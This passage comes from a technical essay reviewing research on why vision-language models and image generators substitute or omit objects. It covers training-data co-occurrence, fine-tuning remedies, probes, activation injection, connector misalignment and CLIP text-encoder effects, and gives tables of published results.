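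The researchers also withheld pairs from a set of ten objects that were more realistic, including a bicycle, a couch, a dog and a laptop. For withheld pairs, the models often drew only one object or a wrong second one. That resembles the tea cup failure, but many of these pairs may not have been new to the models. The published grid lists bicycle–couch and couch–bicycle as different pairs, and the researchers withheld the first but never the second. Unless the order affected the layout of the scene, the models had seen bicycles with couches. Pairs of identical objects, such as two laptops, were new, but drawing one laptop instead of two is an omission rather than a substitution.

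Captions can also be changed while the pictures stay the same. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) was prompted by an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so a model may have trouble separating the colour from the fruit. Adding the word "red" to these captions might help as much as adding yellow strawberries, although it would not change how often any colour appears in the pictures. The researchers studied the effect of missing information by training small models to draw red and blue circles and triangles from descriptions that left out varying amounts of detail.

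### Training against associated objects

Training a large vision-language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually alter the data for a short period of further training. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's own captions to build a graph of which objects it tends to mention together. They then replaced about a fifth of the sentences in each caption, mostly later ones, with false sentences about objects that the graph linked to the rest of the caption. The model wrote these sentences without seeing the picture, from openings such as "There is a chair". Finally, they trained the model to prefer its original captions to the altered ones.

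They also tried false sentences about random objects, and false captions made by swapping in the name of an associated object instead of adding a sentence. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B named absent objects after each kind of training.

| False captions used in training | Captions with an absent object (%) | Absent objects among all objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 13.7 |
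| Sentences about associated objects | 38.1 | 9.2 |
| Sentences about random objects | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Names of associated objects swapped in | 49.6 | 13.5 |

Sentences about random objects lowered the first measure by 6.6 points, and sentences about associated objects lowered it by 12.9, so about half of the improvement depended on the association. This is one of the few experiments that change only the association in the training data. But it does not show where the association came from, because the graph records the model's captions, not its original training data. Training on associated objects would help most if the model's usual errors involved those objects, whatever caused the errors.

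The last row of the table is the most relevant to substitution, because its altered captions replace one object's name with another's. Training against these captions hardly helped. Lu and colleagues suggest that the swapped names clashed with the rest of the caption, which made the false captions too easy to recognise. The scores in the table are CHAIR measures, which do not separate substitutions from additions.

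Some of the "false" sentences may have been true, because Lu and colleagues treated an object as absent if the model's caption did not mention it. The training may therefore have taught the model to leave out objects it could detect. Its score on POPE's yes-or-no questions did not improve, going from 85.9 to 85.6.

### Fine-tuning on misleading scenes

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to resist misleading associations in general. The researchers started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, meaning cues that often accompany an answer without making it true, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each case, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which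 the cue changed the accuracy of one of three models by at least 30 points.

In 33 percent of the cases, the cue was an object that often appears with something else. For example, a model mistook a person walking with ski poles for a skier. Fifteen models scored between 17 and 35 percent on the original pictures, below the 41 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o's low score is unsurprising because the questions came from its own errors. The models scored 24 to 50 percent on the generated pictures with the cue and 68 to 85 percent on ordinary questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

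Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives the models' accuracy on the original pictures for the unseen correlations and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary (%) | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations (%) | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
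| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The test used only about 25 unseen correlations, but gains of around 40 points are too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to rely less on shortcuts and attend more to the whole scene. The models may also have learned that the obvious answer is wrong, because it was wrong in every misleading picture they trained on. This would help with new misleading pictures but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 to 17 points. Testing the models on pictures in which the cue is correct, such as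 a person with ski poles who is skiing, would show whether they had learned to look more carefully or just to distrust the cue.

Under either reading, the fine-tuning reduced errors from correlations it did not cover, without changing the pretraining counts or adding balanced examples of the test cases. A drop in errors after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that pretraining counts caused them. Similarly, if researchers fine-tuned a model on pictures of cows with doughnuts and it stopped mistaking the cows for pigs, the extra training might have made it better at recognising cows in general.

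### Masked objects and the output layer

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tested models on pictures from the models' own training data. They sampled 500 photographs from COCO's training set and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. Human annotators confirmed that the object was no longer visible. In the resulting benchmark, POPEv2, a model must say whether the object is present in the original picture and in the masked one.

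LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported 51 percent of the masked objects. The rate was about 35 percent for three sizes of InternVL2. It rose with size for Qwen2-VL, from 6 percent for the 2B model (2 billion parameters) to 22 percent for the 7B model and 36 percent for the 72B model.

A yes can be reasonable. If a leash leads to a black rectangle, a dog is a good guess. Some models may also have memorized the individual photograph, and LLaVA-1.5 did better on masked pictures from COCO's validation set, which it had not trained on. Pair counts can explain a model learning from many pictures that dogs go with leashes, but not its memorizing one picture of a dog. And because the mask puts nothing in the object's place, a wrong yes adds an object rather than substituting one for another. *HII-DPO* (2026) also removes prominent objects from pictures and finds that models may still describe what usually belongs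 in the scene. It says that frequent pairing of scenes and objects in the training data may partly explain this.

Li and colleagues then developed a method called Obliviate to make models unlearn such errors. A model first writes new captions for pictures in its training data. Wherever it mentions an object that the reference caption does not support, the method extracts that part of the sentence. Further training then minimises

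L = L_AR + α × L_DB

L_AR is the usual loss for predicting correct text. L_DB is the log probability of the extracted false passages, so minimising it makes them less likely. The weight α has to be small, because at 0.05 the model did worse than at 0.02 and sometimes repeated itself. Obliviate updates only the output layer, which contains about 2 percent of the parameters and converts the model's last internal vector into a score for each possible next token.

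The next table shows how often models reported masked and visible objects before and after Obliviate. The figures for visible objects after training are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Masked objects reported, before → after (%) | Visible objects reported, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 15.8 | 95.4 → 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.0 → 22.6 | 94.4 → 83.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8 → 20.0 | 92.8 → 85.8 |
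| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 34.2 → 29.6 | 94.4 → 91.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8 → 8.4 | 88.4 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 → 9.6 | 96.2 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8 → 9.6 | 94.6 → 85.0 |

Six of the seven models reported fewer masked objects but also missed more visible ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, overall accuracy rose from 72 to 83 percent. Much of that gain could come from answering no more often. If the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for present and absent objects, removing its bias toward yes would have raised accuracy to about 80 percent without making it any better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

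A preference for answering yes cannot affect captions, but the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object still fell from 46.7 to 34.7 percent. The newer models improved much less. Qwen2-VL-72B's share, for example, fell from 15.4 to 15.2 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias sits mainly in the output layer. Training all of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's parameters, or small additions throughout the network, lowered its POPEv2 score, whereas Obliviate raised it. The output layer also gave higher scores to absent objects that often accompany what is in the picture, such as a television or a laptop when there is a remote control. But changing the output layer can also correct an error that began in earlier layers, because lowering the final score for "TV" keeps it out of the caption wherever the error began.

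The other evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, probes for dogs were right on about 95 percent or more of 177 pictures with the dog masked, while the model's own answers were right on 81 percent. Information about the missing dog seems to reach the last layer without always affecting the answer. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they averaged the vectors from many tokens, whereas the output layer receives only the final token's vector. Also, none of the test pictures showed a dog, so a probe biased towards "no dog" would have scored well anyway.

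## Where in the model the replacement arises

Obliviate's results do not show where in a model the replacement arises. When a vision-language model describes a cow beside a doughnut as a pig, the error could arise in three places. The vision encoder may produce vectors that fit a pig better than a cow. The link between vision and language, such as LLaVA's connector, may lose the details that distinguish the two animals. Or the language model may receive vectors that clearly represent a cow and still write "pig" because the doughnut makes that word more likely.

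Researchers could tell these faults apart by training a simple classifier to distinguish cows from pigs at two points in the model, and by rewording the request while keeping the picture the same:

| Faulty part | Cow recognisable in the encoder's output | Cow recognisable in what the language model receives | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | No | No | Small |
| Link | Yes | Barely | Can change the answer, but not reliably to "cow" |
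| Language model | Yes | Yes | Can change "pig" to "cow" |

If the link barely distinguishes cows from pigs, the model should also fail on a cow standing alone, but if the expectation comes from the doughnut, it should disappear when the doughnut is removed.

In an image generator, the text encoder may merge the prompt's concepts, so that the vector for "cow" takes on information from "doughnut". A generator with this fault should draw a good cow from "a cow" and a worse one from the full prompt, and changing the word order should change the result. This fault could have contributed to the original error, because the redrawn cow already looked partly like a pig before the system described it.

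### What the encoder detects when the full model fails

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected the questions about COCO photographs that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the version of POPE where absent objects are chosen at random. They tested LLaVA's CLIP encoder alone on the same questions by measuring how well each picture matched a text such as "A photo of a fork". The encoder was right 83 percent of the time. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's prior.

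The 83 percent is barely above the 82 percent that an encoder test would have scored by always returning "present". The published precision (83.7 percent) and recall (98.3 percent) imply that about 82 percent of these questions concerned objects that were in the picture, so LLaVA's errors were mostly denials of things that were there. When the object was absent, the test still returned "present" about 85 percent of the time. The result is consistent with an encoder that detects the cow, but it does not show that the encoder rejects the pig.

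Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's output probabilities with those of its language model given only the text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated, so the wrong answers were closer to the language model's text-only output. A dominant prior would produce this pattern, but so would a link that let little visual evidence through, because the language model would then have to rely on its prior.

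Their remedy adjusts the score of each possible next token:

new score = l_m + α (l_m − l_u)

Here l_m is the token's score with the picture and l_u is its score without it. The simpler version sets α to 1, and the other raises α when the two sets of probabilities are close. In the earlier example, a 3:1 prior for the pig combined with visual evidence of 2:1 for the cow to give odds of 1.5:1 for the pig. With α at 1, the odds become 1.5² / 3, or 0.75:1, and the model writes "cow". This equals 3 × (1/2)², so the method counts the visual evidence twice and leaves the prior unchanged. It would help equally if the prior were too strong or if the link had weakened the evidence.

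Accuracy on POPE rose by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5, 7.21 for Qwen-VL and 8.38 for InstructBLIP. Little of this seems to come from associations between objects. Averaged over three image datasets, LLaVA-1.5 gained 4.4 points when the absent objects were chosen at random, 5.4 when they were common objects and 5.5 when they were objects that often appear with those in the picture.

This is to be expected, because the question "Is there a fork in the image?" doesn't mention the dining table. Without the picture, the language model can't infer a fork from the table. If seeing the table makes the model expect a fork, that effect is part of l_m but not of l_u, so the method strengthens it. In captioning, however, once the model has written "a doughnut next to a", its text-only scores do reflect what usually accompanies doughnuts, and subtracting them could help the model write "cow". In one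 illustration, the method lowers the score of "whale" and raises that of "bear", the animal in the picture.

### The same picture with different words

A cleaner test of the language prior changes the words and leaves the picture alone. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave vision-language models a picture and a caption with one word missing. They measured the prior by comparing the wrong word that the model would choose without the picture to the right word:

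prior = P(wrong word | text) / [P(wrong word | text) + P(right word | text)]

In one picture, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is holding. When the caption ended with "holding up to her" and a blank, the model's prior from the text alone for "nose" over "face" was 0.998, and it still answered "nose" when given the picture. When the ending was "holding in front of her", the prior fell to 0.148 and the model correctly answered "face".

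The model's vision encoder and connector do not receive the caption, so they passed the same information to the language model both times. The change must therefore have arisen in the language model. A weak link between the vision encoder and the language model could still have given the language model's prior more influence. However, Fang and colleagues kept only pairs of captions for which the model had correctly answered separate questions about the picture, so the relevant visual information had evidently reached the language model.

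Another of their examples gives a rough idea of how strong a prior has to be to override the picture. For "A man holding a … at the dinner table", the model chose "corn", although the right word was "baby". Moving the dinner table to the start of the sentence lowered the prior for "corn" from 0.996 to 0.885, and the model then chose "baby". The text alone still favoured "corn" by almost 8:1, so the picture must have favoured "baby" by more than that. If the model combines odds as Bayes' rule does, and the picture counted equally under both wordings, the visual evidence favoured "baby" by somewhere between 8:1 and 270:1. Evidence that strong would have outweighed a 3:1 prior for a pig beside a doughnut.

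The competing word in these tests usually names something else in the picture, so the model may be choosing the wrong one of two visible things, whereas no pig was visible in the cow example. Fang and colleagues also point out that they selected their 500 pairs of captions to show that such changes can happen, not to measure how often they do, and that rewording may affect the model in ways that don't involve the prior.

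Fang and colleagues' wider results suggest that a strong prior seldom overrides correctly recognised evidence. They tested five models and looked at cases where a model had answered all the separate questions correctly. In these cases, the models filled in the right word 93 to 98 percent of the time when the prior was below 0.99, and 90 to 96 percent of the time when it was higher. Every model did worse with the higher prior, but the groups were mostly small. Fang and colleagues add that such errors are becoming harder to find in stronger models.

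When a model kept its text-only mistake after receiving the picture, it could still confirm that the right thing was there 64 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. But it rejected the misleading alternative only 16 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 61 percent when the picture had corrected the mistake. In the cow example, the model would agree that there is a cow and also that there is a pig, and its prior would determine which one it writes.

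### Putting an absent object into the model

If a doughnut can bring a pig to mind, so to speak, the pig must be able to get from the model's internal vectors into the caption. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested that step with Gemma-3-27B. They recorded the model's vectors for a picture of an object, such as a pizza, and subtracted the average over pictures of many objects. This left a direction v that represents the pizza. Then they showed the model a photograph without a pizza and altered its vector h at every image position, in layer 21 of the language model's 62:

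h ← h + 0.2 × ‖h‖ × v

When the researchers added a vector one fifth as long as the original, 87 percent of the captions for 108 COCO photographs mentioned the absent object. No captions mentioned it when they added nothing, a random direction, or a direction for an unrelated object. A direction derived from the object's name, added while the model wrote its answer, put the object into 5 percent of captions at the same strength and 42 percent at double the strength.

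Yes-or-no questions gave very different results. The model wrongly reported the absent object in 7 percent of photographs without an injection and in 12 to 19 percent with one. Unrelated or random injections caused similar increases, so the change was not specific to the injected object. A model can evidently mention a pizza in its caption and still deny, when asked, that the photograph contains one. Neither a yes nor a no therefore reliably shows whether substitution has occurred.

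Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise in this way. A doughnut in an image may activate "pig" far more weakly than a deliberate injection does. The layer could matter as well. In tests with a plain grey picture, injections at the image positions made the model report the object when they were made from layer 5 to layer 21, but not at layers 29 or 37. The study also counted mentions of the new object without checking whether the original one had disappeared, so many of these errors may be additions rather than replacements.

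Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, came closer to a true swap by replacing LLaVA-1.5's visual vectors for one object with vectors typical of another. The replacements were sampled at random to match the average and main patterns of variation in a few pictures of the new object. For a photograph of a truck on a snowy residential street, the model described three giraffes standing in the snow. Across 150 photographs, the caption named the new object 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.0 percent for the best single-direction method.

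Here the yes-or-no answers changed too. When asked whether the new object was present, the unedited model answered no 98 percent of the time, and the edited model answered yes 88 percent of the time. The edited model still answered no about an unrelated object. Gemma's answers may have changed less because the injection left the evidence for the original scene in place, or because the two studies used different models.

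Giraffes are rare on snowy streets, so LLaVA was relying on its visual input rather than on what usually appears in such a scene. If an encoder produced pig-like vectors for a cow, the language model would probably write "pig" whether or not a doughnut was present.

### When vision and language do not connect

The best evidence that the replacement arises in the link between the vision encoder and the language model comes from Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B without image-text pairs for 15 concepts, including zebras, bananas and umbrellas. The vision encoder had learned to classify pictures of all 15, and the language model could explain what a zebra is. Yet the combined models named the withheld concept in only 21.5 percent of pictures, compared with 87.3 percent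 for a model trained on the full data.

Many of the errors were substitutions. The model described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", an umbrella as a kite and bananas as peeled oranges. The zebra's stripes had reached the language model, but the animal's identity had not. None of these errors required a misleading object nearby, although a grassy background may have made "giraffe" more likely. Accuracy was about the same (19.6 percent) when the researchers asked only for the main object, so guessing from context contributed little to the score.

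Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by a mismatch between how vision models and language models arrange concepts. Suppose the vision encoder represents a zebra as the sum of a horse and stripes, and a linear connector T has learned to turn horses and stripes into the right language vectors:

v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes)

T v(zebra) = T v(horse) + T v(stripes) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

The connector can map zebras correctly without having trained on any only if the language model's vector w(zebra) is the same sum. More generally, Gideoni and colleagues prove that a perfect linear connector exists only if every such relation among the vision vectors also holds among the language vectors. This condition does not hold in practice. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", text models placed the right concept among their top ten over 75 percent of the time, and vision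 models less than 45 percent. The researchers do not expect larger models to remove the mismatch, because pictures and texts contain different information.

This shows that a faulty link can cause substitutions, but the conditions were extreme. The researchers used an encoder that had never been trained on captions, whereas LLaVA normally uses CLIP, which has. They also removed nearly every example of each concept, whereas ordinary training sets include cows. COCO's 80 object categories include cows and doughnuts but not pigs, so a model trained on it should be more likely to mistake a pig for a cow than the reverse. A faulty link is more plausible when an animal looks unlike the cows in the training pairs, as the half-pig in the redrawn picture may have. Gideoni and colleagues have not yet shown that repairing the mismatch reduces errors.

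### Prompts whose words run together

Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out the train when prompted with "rusty tracks with an old train", but drew both objects for "an old train with rusty tracks". *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to CLIP's text encoder, which builds each word's vector from that word and the words before it. In the failed prompt, the vector for "train" weighted "tracks" (0.061) more heavily than "train" itself (0.055). In the successful prompt, the vector for "tracks" weighted "tracks" itself (0.077) more heavily than "train" (0.044).

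In the failed case, "train" and "tracks" then attended to almost the same parts of the emerging picture, and the generator drew only tracks there. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) likewise found that words with more similar vectors attend to more similar regions. Stable Diffusion could draw the train and the tracks from separate prompts, so it had learned both objects. When Tong and colleagues retrained the text encoder to reduce the excessive weight, people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5, though on only 30 comparisons.

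One proposed explanation for the missing train is a one-way correlation, in which trains imply tracks but not the reverse. Word order could also explain it. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion favours the first of two objects by 2.3 to 1. *Inference-Time CLIP Embedding Manipulation for Compositional Text-to-Image Alignment*, by Hong, Choi and colleagues, found that CLIP's vectors are less certain for concepts named later, which makes those concepts easier to lose. The train may therefore have vanished because it was named second, whatever the first object was. A prompt like "rusty tracks with an old piano" would test this. The reversed prompt, which names the train first, is also easier to satisfy because most pictures of trains show tracks anyway.

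Tong and colleagues' account covers cases where a requested object goes missing, but it is hard to extend to the tea cup. In "a tea cup of iced coke", CLIP's vector for "cup" is the same with or without "of iced coke", because those words come later, so the coke cannot have corrupted it. SDXL, which drew the glass, uses text encoders that work this way. The cup must therefore be lost later, when the generator combines the words with the picture. Zhao and colleagues' repair, which draws the tea cup first, also suggests this because it leaves the text encoder unchanged.

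Evidence from newer generators also suggests that the failure arises after the text encoder. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1-Dev and SD3.5-Medium, which process words and image patches together, so the vectors for the words change as the picture forms. In FLUX, they trained classifiers to predict from an object's word vector whether the object would be missing. Classifiers for the early layers did little better than chance, while the best one for the middle layers was right 91 percent of the time. If the text encoder had already determined which objects would be missing, the early layers should have contained some sign of it. Strengthening the pattern that marks a missing object raised FLUX's success rate from 81 to 92 percent with two objects and from 18 to 40 percent with six.

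*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) offers an account that does fit replacement. It describes prompts in which the model associates one concept with something that conflicts with another concept. When FLUX draws "a woman writing with a dart", it gives the woman a pen. The paper's attention maps show that "writing" and "dart" compete for the same area around the hand, and that "writing" dominates. The tea cup fits this pattern well, since the glass replaces the cup as the pen replaces the dart.

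Mistakes made in the early steps then persist. Given a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, FLUX laid out a night scene with a moon in the first steps and never corrected it. When the researchers started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and switched to the full prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals became a wolf and a bat. The researchers attribute these associations to the training data, but they inferred them from the model's images and attention maps and did not count anything in the data.

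### Faults that would remain without co-occurrence

A model could still replace a cow with a pig even if the two animals had appeared beside doughnuts equally often in its training pictures and captions. The language model could favor "pig" because of text it had learned from without pictures, or because the request hinted at something pink. The link between the encoder and the language model could fail on an unusual cow if the training pairs contained too few like it, whatever stood next to them. The encoder could miss a small cow beside a large doughnut, or match "pig" to the pink icing through concept association bias. In a generator, CLIP's one-way processing of the prompt would still put later words at a disadvantage, whatever they meant.

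Co-occurrence may, however, explain the merging of related prompt words. CLIP's text encoder learned from captions and their images, so if it ties "train" more closely to "tracks" than to "piano", captions that mention both trains and tracks are the most likely source. Co-occurrence also clearly contributes to the errors that Huberman and colleagues describe, since a generator can only have learned from its training data that howling goes with a moon or coke with a glass.

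The model trained on balanced data might therefore still misname the cow when the picture was unclear. But replacing a plain bread roll with a doughnut should no longer make "pig" a more likely mistake, except through the colour of the icing or what the language model had learned from text alone.
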